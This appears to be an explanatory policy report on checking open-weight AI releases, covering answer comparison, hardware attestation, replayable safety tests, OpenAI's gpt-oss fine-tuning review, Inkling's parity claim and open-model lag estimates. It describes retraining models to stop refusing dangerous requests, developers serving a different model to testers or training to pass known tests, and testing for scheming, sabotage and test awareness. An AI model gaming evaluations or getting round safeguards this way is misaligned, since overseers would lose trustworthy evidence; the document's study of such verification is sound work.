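Testers who never held the weights can compare behaviour instead. While the model is still in service, they send it a fixed set of prompts and save the answers and the settings. After the release, they run the same prompts on the published weights. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies will give different answers. The testers must therefore check whether the two sets of answers differ more than two sets from the same model would.

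Moonshot already uses this method to check the many other companies that run its open models and sell access to them. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that the company found Kimi K2 performed inconsistently from one seller to another. Its checking tool sends a standard set of prompts to a seller's service. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents a version of the tool, the software then compares why the model stopped writing and what requests it made to outside tools, such as a search engine, with the results from Moonshot's own API.

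To check a release condition, testers would run the comparison the other way, using the published weights as the reference and testing the developer's own service against them. Moonshot AI's experience suggests that they would often find innocent differences. Sellers who start from the same weights may round the numbers differently or run them on faulty software. Moonshot writes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it learned "the hard way" that opening a model is only half the job, and the other half is making sure it runs correctly elsewhere. A mismatch is a reason to ask the developer questions, but it doesn't prove that the developer swapped the model.

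How many answers the testers need depends on how small a difference they want to detect. Suppose they record whether the model uses a tool, and the hosted model does so with probability p while the published one does so with probability q. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need roughly this many answers from each:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

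Testers need about 385 answers from each model if the rates are 60% and 50%, but about 38,000 if they are 60% and 59%. They can get more information from each prompt by comparing the full text of the answers, or the probability that the model gives to each word if the API provides it.

Total exam scores provide much less information about which model was released. Moonshot's reference score for Kimi K2.6 on a set of 2025 math competition problems is 98.4%. Another strong model could get the same score but respond quite differently to requests for help with a cyberattack.

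The comparison's most serious gap is rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a set of 100,000 ordinary prompts has only about a 10% chance of containing one that triggers it. A developer could remove such a flaw from the published version, or add one, and the comparison would probably miss it. The developer could also recognise the test prompts and send them to a different model, so testers should use ordinary-looking prompts from many accounts. The hosted service may also include filters and hidden instructions that aren't in the weights. Unless the developer discloses these or switches them off, testers are comparing the weights alone with the whole service.

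### Proof from the hardware

Secure hardware can link an answer to a particular file without revealing the file. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets outsiders check signatures made with that key.

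In attestation, a tester first sends the machine a fresh random number. The chip computes a hash of the program it is about to run, and the program computes a hash of the weights as it loads them. The chip then signs a statement containing both hashes and the random number, so the tester knows the statement isn't a copy from an earlier session. The tester checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the weights' hash against the one the developer published. If the program also signs each prompt and answer, the tester can show which weights produced each answer.

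This closes the main gap in a hash commitment, since the tester no longer has to take the developer's word for which files are in use. But the tester now has to trust the chipmaker, and to trust that nobody with physical access to the machine has defeated its protections. Someone independent also has to read the program, because its signed statement is worthless if the program misreports the weights' hash.

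Attestation is harder for larger models. Kimi K3's files would fill twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model would take more memory. The sealed system would have to include every chip and the connections between them.

Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. A developer could run the committed model on attested machines for the testers and serve a different model to the public from unattested ones. To rule this out, the developer would have to let customers request attestation during normal use. Even then, attestation would show only which model gave the answers, not whether the testers asked the right questions.

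### Tests that the public can replay

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed combining these methods so that the public could rerun a developer's safety tests. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, had invited Tang to help publish the system that chooses posts for the "For You" feed on X. Tang thought that releasing the weights in use could help fraudsters and would not establish which system the company had released.

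Tang sees the same weakness in the safety reports that developers publish with new models. The testing software may be open, but outsiders cannot confirm that the developer tested the model they are using or that it published every exchange. Tang compares this with operating systems, where each component now normally has a hash so that people can check that two copies are the same.

Under Tang's remedy, every version of the model in service would have its hash in its name, and the developer would run it so that the same input always gave exactly the same output. The developer would then run its safety tests inside a trusted execution environment and keep a complete, unalterable record of them. Finally, it would place an identical copy of the model in escrow, to be opened on a schedule fixed in advance. Once the copy was public, anyone could check its hash and replay the tests.

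If replay were exactly repeatable, it would be a far more powerful check than comparing answers statistically, because a single different word would show that something had changed, without the need for thousands of samples. Ordinary services aren't exactly repeatable. Their computers add numbers in slightly different orders depending on how busy they are, and the resulting rounding differences can change a word. To make replay exact, the developer would have to fix its software and hardware settings and record every random choice, which would probably slow the model down.

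Putting the hash in the model's name would take little effort. With Grok, it would have shown customers that "grok-3" had become a different model in May 2026, and it would have settled whether the released model was Grok 2 or 2.5. The other steps run into two difficulties.

**Some tests are too dangerous to publish.** A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon contains expert questions, and the record of a model that did well contains the answers. Tang's plan partly solves this problem by including hashes of the inputs, so a developer can publish a hash of each question and keep the question secret. The developer should add random text to each question before hashing it, so that people can't guess likely questions and check their guesses. Vetted specialists, perhaps at a government institute, could later read the questions and confirm that nobody had swapped any.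 The public would know that the test had not changed but couldn't judge whether it was any good.

Tang's schedule delays disclosure until other open models are equally capable, which makes disclosure less harmful. A correct recipe for a pathogen would still be unsafe to publish, even if several models could write it. Replay would therefore be limited to vetted people for the most dangerous subjects, but it could be fully public for subjects such as bias, honesty and how often a model refuses harmless requests.

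**Developers could train on published tests.** Once the questions are online, they can end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. That model may then do well on the test without being any safer. Releasing the questions doesn't undermine the original result if the developer published the model's hash first, because that model can't have been trained on the published copy. Later models could be, so somebody has to keep writing new questions.

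Publishing only a sample would slow this down. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and an outside body picks 100 at random after the developer has committed to its complete record. If the developer had falsified 5% of the answers, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it had falsified only 1%, the chance would be about 65%. The other 900 questions would stay secret and could be used again.

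Replay can't reveal training done before the commitment. A developer that wrote or had seen the test could have taught the model to refuse those exact requests, and a replay would reproduce the refusals. The developer could also have run the test on ordinary machines, adjusted the model until it passed and recorded only the last attempt. An outside tester can prevent both by writing the questions and withholding them until the developer has published the hash and the sealed machine is running. Tang's record would then also reduce the need to trust either party's summary where secrecy between developer and evaluator limits what they publish.

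For open weights, the tests should include adversarial fine-tuning. Testers could do this inside the sealed environment, record each modified version's hash and destroy the copies afterwards.

The escrow could enforce a promise like xAI's. If an independent body held Grok 3 with instructions to publish it on a certain day, it could do so even if the company's owner or priorities changed. But that body would have to protect valuable weights from theft, and it would need the power to halt publication if someone discovered a serious danger. It would also need a release condition that it could apply. A date is simple to apply, but Tang's own example is a parity condition, under which the model opens when public models already "dominate on all tracked risks", and the holder would need someone to decide when that had happened.

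## gpt-oss in 2025: outside experts review the developer's tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. With GPT-2 it had published smaller versions and watched for misuse. This time it retrained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, measured the result and asked outside experts to criticise the method. The experts improved the tests, but OpenAI set the threshold for passing and had not told them what it was two months after the release.

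### The delay and the condition

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the model on 31 March 2025. He first postponed it in June, citing an unexpected technical breakthrough, according to ActuIA's *OpenAI delays launch of its open weight reasoning model again*. In July, a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again. The explanation, quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, was that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". His colleague Aidan Clark said the extra care was needed because "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

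Altman gave no new date and named no result that the model had to achieve. OpenAI set out the condition only when it published the weights on 5 August, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The condition comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that defines a "High" level of capability. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI's best systems had already come close to this level or reached it, and the company had been treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product, as High in biology since July.

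OpenAI asked whether a skilled attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it was releasing, to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. As a parity condition, it also asked whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in dangerous biology. It answered no to both. The framework covers a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but OpenAI didn't try hostile retraining there because it thought the model was too far below High for a little more training to matter.

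### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the attacker OpenAI had in mind as one who knows machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The final training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The attacker could therefore perhaps afford the run and mainly lacks the skill to carry it out.

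The team used reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds more likely. They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero with little loss of ability. Then they made two specialised versions.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to answer questions with a web browser, using a mix of public and private question sets. In early experiments, the model had trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI had o3, one of its closed models, insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

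For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

OpenAI's researchers compared the specially trained gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. They did not retrain the open models in the same way, so the comparison probably understates how dangerous an attacker could make them. This favours OpenAI's conclusion, because if a specially trained gpt-oss only matches its rivals as released, it adds little to what attackers can already get.

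### What the tests found

On biology, the results depended heavily on the test.

| Test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below both |
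| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The model could answer biology questions better than many specialists but was worse at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI relied on this weakness when it judged that the model was not High. This is reasonable, since a novice in a laboratory would presumably need a lot of help with failed experiments.

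The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other biology tests in the paper. That one-point lead is uncertain. Wallace and colleagues experimented on a near-final version of gpt-oss, and in the model card, which covers the released version, o3 scored higher on every biology test that OpenAI ran itself.

Compared with the open models, it was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA and within the margin of error of all three on the long written answers. gpt-oss clearly beat all three only on TroubleshootingBench, and did so even before the hostile training. For that test, OpenAI had commissioned scientists to write up procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online, so no model could have memorised the answers. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may slightly increase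 the biological capability available from open models.

The hostile training achieved much less in cybersecurity. On the professional challenges, the retrained model finished three percentage points below o3, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without help. Most failures came from running slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning promising approaches, rather than from a lack of hacking skill. Other methods of improving the model's performance added four points at most. The team also estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges through repeated attempts alone would take about 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on somebody else's network probably could not.

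### Who saw what

OpenAI brought in three outside reviewers: METR, which evaluates the dangerous capabilities of AI models; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied how well AI agents can hack. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with the researchers.

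In October, METR (2025) gave its own account of the review. The draft's preliminary results, and the transcripts OpenAI supplied with it, came from hostile training of o4-mini, a different OpenAI model, so METR was commenting on a trial run of the experiments. OpenAI took the reviewers' advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss. METR read the published paper to check how OpenAI had followed up, but by then the weights were already out.

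OpenAI also set the limits of the review. A recommendation counted only if it concerned catastrophic risk, aimed to draw out more of the model's abilities or improve the tests, and was feasible for OpenAI within 14 working days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it. In its model card, OpenAI says the reviewers' task was to "independently review and validate" its method, which could easily suggest a broader endorsement.

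Besides reading written material, the outside group SecureBio tested a retrained version of gpt-oss on automated exams, longer biological design tasks and exercises with AI agents. Its staff also probed the model by hand. However, only OpenAI had carried out the hostile training that produced this version.

SecureBio's results supported OpenAI's first conclusion better than its second. The retrained model was less reliable than o3 overall, which fits the claim that it was below High. But it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model then available for comparison, with a lead of about three to five points on the automated exams. On that evidence, gpt-oss would have advanced open models somewhat. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself and found them competitive, so the case for parity depends largely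 on comparisons that OpenAI ran alone. It also depends on timing, since other open models can catch up with a new model if its release is delayed by a few weeks.

OpenAI made the final decision. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. The outside reviewers' recommendations went to this committee and to the researchers, but the outside reviewers had no vote.

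### Which advice OpenAI took

By OpenAI's count, the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. Some of these changed the experiment substantially. OpenAI added the training data on faulty lab procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, updated its virology test and separated refusals from wrong answers, because counting them together can make a capable model look harmless.

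OpenAI also explained why it had declined three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model make several attempts on every test and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain. Another was to calculate how much an open model could help by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions that made up most of its tests, so the result would reveal little.

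The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it represents real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. METR points out that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, failing only ProtocolQA. Without that test, o3 would have beaten the experts on all of them, and the argument that gpt-oss was safe because it was weaker than o3 would have looked much less convincing. OpenAI kept ProtocolQA, saying it measured something the other tests missed. The new TroubleshootingBench made the verdict less dependent on ProtocolQA, since o3 and gpt-oss both fell short of the experts there too.

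METR made 17 of the recommendations and called six of them urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six and only partly addressed the other, which was to set out clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI lists that recommendation as implemented. This disagreement probably explains why METR reports that OpenAI counted nine METR recommendations as adopted, while METR's own assessments add up to eight.

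METR's complaint is well founded. On the test of practical knowledge, every model scored above the 80th-percentile expert but below the experts' consensus answer. Whether gpt-oss "beat the experts" depends on which baseline OpenAI uses, and OpenAI hasn't published that. It first told METR that it reached its verdicts through a "holistic process". When METR asked again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning it had fixed them before seeing the results. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

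The public learned this only because METR published its account, which required OpenAI's approval under a confidentiality agreement. METR says the approval process did not alter its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove one passage comparing the published paper's treatment of criteria with an earlier draft's. OpenAI regards its drafts as confidential. The account appeared eleven weeks after the weights were released.

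### Reviewing a method and repeating a test

A good review can establish that an experiment was worth running. METR could tell OpenAI that its biology training data looked too different from the test it most needed to pass, and OpenAI could fix that before the real run. A reviewer who reads about an experiment can also notice a missing test, an unrealistic attacker or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results.

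But a reader has to assume that the developer did what it described, and did it competently. This is a particular problem for adversarial fine-tuning, where failing to make a model dangerous is taken as evidence that it is safe. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss reach High and could not. Poor training settings would produce the same result even if the model could reach High, and a reviewer may be unable to tell from a written account which explanation is correct.

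Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can reach High, and that one team's training would reveal this 70% of the time if the model can. If the team fails, the chance that the model can reach High falls to about 7%. If a review first improves the experiment so that it would succeed 80% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 5%. If instead a second team starts from scratch, with the same 70% success rate, and also fails, the chance falls to about 2%. The second team would add much less if it borrowed the first team's data and software, because it would probably fail for the same reasons.

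Repeating tests also catches measurement errors. METR reports that an early version of ProtocolQA overstated the models' performance, and that OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. The correction lowered scores on the test that mattered most, which made release easier to justify. Nothing suggests that the correction was wrong, and METR was satisfied with it. Still, readers of the paper have to accept the new scores, which an outsider could have confirmed by marking the answers independently.

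SecureBio tested a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had retrained, so it could check how capable that version was without needing the equipment to produce it. This did not show whether better training would have produced a more dangerous version. On Brundage and colleagues' scale of assurance levels, METR's review resembles the lowest, where auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. SecureBio's tests go some way towards the next level.

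### Who should set the terms

OpenAI chose the threshold, the attacker's budget and the reviewers, and each choice could have biased the result. METR gives the example of a biology start-up with a larger budget than OpenAI's imagined attacker. The start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, which other people could then adapt for harm. OpenAI left this possibility out of the scenario it asked METR to consider. Because the weights are already public, OpenAI could do nothing if such a company appeared.

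OpenAI argues in its defence that hardly anyone else could have done the work. It used the same training software as for its own reasoning models, a budget that few non-profits could match, and biology data that took expertise to assemble. Most attackers would have none of these. An outside team with a tenth of the money and weaker tools would probably have got less out of the model, and its failure would have been less reassuring than OpenAI's.

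This is a good reason for the developer to run the training, but not for it to keep the threshold to itself, since publishing a number takes no computing power. METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. Failing that, it suggests sharing any updates with the public or with outside reviewers before the tests begin. The developer could also let an outside body choose the reviewers and the imagined attacker, and then run the training to that body's specification. Outsiders would supply some of the data and test the retrained model themselves, as SecureBio did, without needing their own data centre.

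Some of OpenAI's choices were not self-serving. It picked a reviewer that went on to criticise it publicly, and it reported results it might have preferred to leave out. For example, OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data as a precaution, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Wallace and colleagues also list ways they may have underestimated the danger: their training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and they had no examples of previously unknown real-world security flaws.

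### After publication

After OpenAI published the weights, anyone with enough money and skill could repeat the experiment. Later independent research has done more to support the reason for such tests than to check OpenAI's verdict. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues studied two other families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They compared the models' dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity before and after removing the safeguards, and found that the difference grew with model size. A developer that tests only the safeguarded version of a model is therefore likely to underestimate its dangerous capabilities by more if the model is large.

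They did not repeat OpenAI's training on gpt-oss, so their results can't confirm or overturn the finding that the model stays below High. Casper and colleagues qualify OpenAI's finding that cutting the biology data had little effect. Other researchers have greatly reduced what models know about dangerous biology by filtering the training data, so OpenAI's result may be due to how it filtered the data rather than a flaw in filtering itself.

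OpenAI has not said what score would count as High, so an outsider who repeated the experiment could obtain a much more capable model and still be unable to show that the original verdict was wrong. A responsible team that succeeded would also have built something it shouldn't share, and might hesitate even to describe it. OpenAI withheld its retrained versions and described its method only in general terms. Because failed attempts are safer to publish than successful ones, a public record full of failures would be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

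The verdict also dates from 2025, while the weights are still in circulation. Better training methods and software for running AI agents can make the same weights more capable, and many of gpt-oss's failures in cybersecurity were of a kind that such software might reduce. Thinking Machines, another American developer, used the same kind of test for its Inkling model in 2026. For any such release, the developer has to leave a margin below the threshold to allow for later improvements, and outsiders can judge whether that margin is wide enough only if they know the threshold.

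## Inkling in 2026: checking a claim of parity with open models

Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. It argued that equally dangerous open models were already available, so one more would probably add no material risk. With gpt-oss, OpenAI had named the rival models and published their scores, but Thinking Machines did neither when it explained its decision. Outsiders therefore have to make the comparison themselves to check the claim.

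### The case for opening Inkling

Inkling's full weights were on Hugging Face by 15 July, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, was to follow after testing. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them at a time. Inkling-Small has 276 billion and uses 12 billion, which makes it cheaper to run. After both were out, Thinking Machines gave its reasons for releasing the weights in an essay, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

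Neither model was among the most capable available, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add risk beyond that of existing open models. It called a finding of parity "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling might make harmful abilities easier to use, because the model is easy to customise and works with images and sound.

Thinking Machines ran three sets of internal tests. One measured what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Another covered direct requests for harmful content and harmful tasks involving software tools. The last paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes, in text, images and audio and across 17 languages. On all three, the company found its models "in line with other open-weight models".

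It then trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking, but the essay describes only the removal of refusals. Testing the effects of such training matters more for Inkling than for most models, because customisation is its selling point. Axios reported that customers could retrain it from the first day on Tinker, the company's own service. Thinking Machines can monitor retraining on Tinker, but it can't see whether someone trains downloaded weights on virology papers.

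Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, looked for breaches of Thinking Machines' own rules for the model.
- Handshake AI, an offshoot of a recruitment site, tested how it treats vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
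- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

### What an outsider can confirm

Anyone with enough computing power can run Inkling and other open models on the same hacking tasks and see which does better. The fair comparison is with the best models people could download on 15 July, which excludes Kimi K3 because Moonshot published its weights twelve days later. This would test the company's conclusion but not its evidence, since the essay gives no scores and names no comparison models. The model card, where developers usually put such detail, is also thin. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found it much shorter than those of other American laboratories.

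Without scores, "in line with" could cover a wide range of differences. Suppose Thinking Machines had given Inkling and a rival 100 tasks each, and both had completed 50. The true difference between them could still be about 14 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence. Narrowing that to 5 points would take nearly 770 tasks per model, or somewhat fewer if both attempted the same ones. To show parity, a developer has to choose the largest difference it would tolerate and run enough tests to rule out anything bigger, because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

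The outside testers' findings are just as hard to interpret, because the company sums up all four in one sentence. It reports that they found no abilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open models allow "or, where relevant", no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. Readers can't tell which testers reached which finding. This matters because safeguards that users can train away are poor evidence about what people could do with the weights.

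Each organisation also covered a different area, so if FAR.AI missed a way of getting Inkling to help with a cyberattack, none of the other three was assigned to find it. The company does not state in the essay whether it paid the testers, who chose the areas, whether any tester could retrain the model or whether the testers were free to publish.

Scale AI has a further possible conflict of interest, because Meta, which develops competing models, bought 49% of it in 2025. Meta might benefit if Scale AI judged a rival harshly, or if it judged leniently and set a convenient precedent for Meta's own releases. Nothing suggests that either happened, and Scale AI's area matters less to the parity claim than FAR.AI's. Still, the company should have disclosed Meta's stake alongside the results, and the essay doesn't mention it.

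Readers also could not tell what result would have made Thinking Machines keep Inkling private. The company calls its essay a high-level framework and concedes that it has not settled what evidence should justify each step towards openness or what should halt the process. It promised a fuller framework with "stop conditions". These would have been most useful before the decision on Inkling, because they could have shown whether the company was prepared to withhold its own model.

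### Measuring the gap from outside

Several groups independent of the developers already track how far open models trail closed ones. They usually express the gap as a lag, meaning how much earlier a closed model first performed as well as the best open model. A developer with a closed model can use this lag to estimate when open models will match it. If the lag is four months, open models should match a closed model launched in January by May.

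*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts open-weight models 93 days behind closed ones on 3 December 2026. The calculation uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The research group Epoch AI used its own index, which combines many benchmarks, and found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026. The average had been about three months in October 2025, according to its *Open-weight models* page. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, on the news site Tom's Hardware, also cites a four-month lag between Chinese open models and leading American ones, from Mozilla's report on open-source AI.

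Epoch's figure depends heavily on what counts as catching up. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch repeatedly draws random samples from its test results and recalculates the scores. It treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The looser rule is reasonable for describing a trend, but it would be risky as a release condition because fewer or noisier tests produce more apparent ties, which would make the condition easier to meet.

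Epoch also warns that its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot train on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

General ability is also an imperfect guide to danger. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of hacking only. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and a model that can hack may still stall if it loses track of a long task.

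In October, Epoch put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a hacking version of Epoch's index. That was between the scores of two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had since reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

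### A four-month rule

Suppose a developer promises to open a model once open models are within four months of the best closed ones. Whether that condition has been met depends on whose measurement of the gap the developer uses.

| Measurement | Date | Lag | Within four months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Yes |
| Epoch AI, general ability | January–May 2026 | 4 months; 6 by the stricter rule | Borderline; no |
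| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | 2026 | 4 months | Borderline |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months | Borderline |
| AISI, simulated network attack | July 2026 | Nearly 7 months | No |
| Mantell and Stewart, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | No |

Without misreporting anything, a developer could choose the first row if it wants to publish or the last if it wants to wait.

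Even with a single source, the result depends on the date and on which open models count. On Raschka's measure, the lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. If none appears by New Year, the rule will stop being met in early January. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so a rule limited to American models would already have failed.

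The choice of index also matters. Before the weights were out, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index in October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, and Claude Fable 5.1 and two other leading closed models each scored 53. Raschka avoided this index because its tests change between versions, which makes it less suitable for comparing models over time.

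The bigger problem is that progress is uneven, so a short lag in time doesn't establish parity in capability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched February's closed models on the short tasks, which put open models about four months behind. A developer with a model as capable as Mythos could then have claimed to meet a four-month rule, even though no open model came close to its abilities.

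A better condition would compare the withheld model directly with named open models on tests of the dangers of concern. It would specify the tests and the largest acceptable difference in advance. The model would have to pass in each area separately, because an average could obscure a large advance in biology if the results in hacking were mediocre.

### When outsiders cannot reach the model

Outside groups can measure a closed model if its developer sells access to it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two governments' testing bodies, compared Kimi K3 with closed models after K3 had launched but before Moonshot published the weights. A model that nobody outside the company can use has no public score. Epoch's data, for instance, list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased, with a blank score.

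Parity is easier to verify than a clean record in one way, because half the evidence is already public. The evaluator can download the open models and test them without anyone's permission. The developer only has to supply the exact version of its own model that it plans to publish, with the outside filters switched off, and either let the evaluator retrain that version or provide one that no longer refuses requests.

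If the developer won't allow this, the next best evidence is its complete test results for both its own model and the open ones, with the settings it used. The settings matter because a developer could make a dangerous model look no more capable than the open ones by allowing it far fewer tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then checked that its comparisons held with 50 million.

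The evaluator should also record what each attempt costs. AISI estimated that one run of its network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did worse. If a new model were as skilled as GLM-5.2 and as cheap as V4-Pro, an attacker could afford nearly 40 times as many attempts as with GLM-5.2. The new model would therefore add considerable risk even if it were no more skilled than existing models.

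Developers may not want competitors to learn how good an unreleased model is, so the evaluator could keep the scores private and publish only its verdict, the comparison models and the difference in scores it tolerated. Outsiders could then check the verdict by repeating the comparison once the weights were released.

### Whether each release justifies the next

Tse and colleagues warn that even when parity claims are well measured, each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases compound. A rule that allows no increase doesn't fully prevent this, because measurement error lets some increases through.

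On a test of 100 tasks where the best open model succeeds 50% of the time, a new model with a true success rate of 57% has about a 16% chance of scoring no better than the open model, and so passing. If six developers each have such a model and test it independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. The model that passes then becomes the new baseline, at 57%, and the next group of developers can repeat the process.

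Developers that don't follow the rule can raise the baseline much faster. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic, which published the work, keeps its own weights closed and competes with Z.AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But Epoch also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for hacking. After its release, any developer could claim parity in hacking for a model up to that level, which was not possible when Inkling came out.

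Publishing a model can make later models more capable, as well as making their release easier to justify. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training.

The main reply is that withholding a model achieves little once people can download an equally capable one. Uren (2026) made a version of this argument in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. It was premature for Mythos itself, because the open model that AISI judged strongest at hacking when it ran its tests, GLM-5.2, matched only earlier and weaker closed models. By October the argument was much stronger, because GLM-5.3 was only five points below Mythos on Epoch's hacking index.

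Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" had Mythos's weights escaped in April, citing how little had visibly changed in the month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3. A few weeks later, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert revisited the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert largely kept to it, but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

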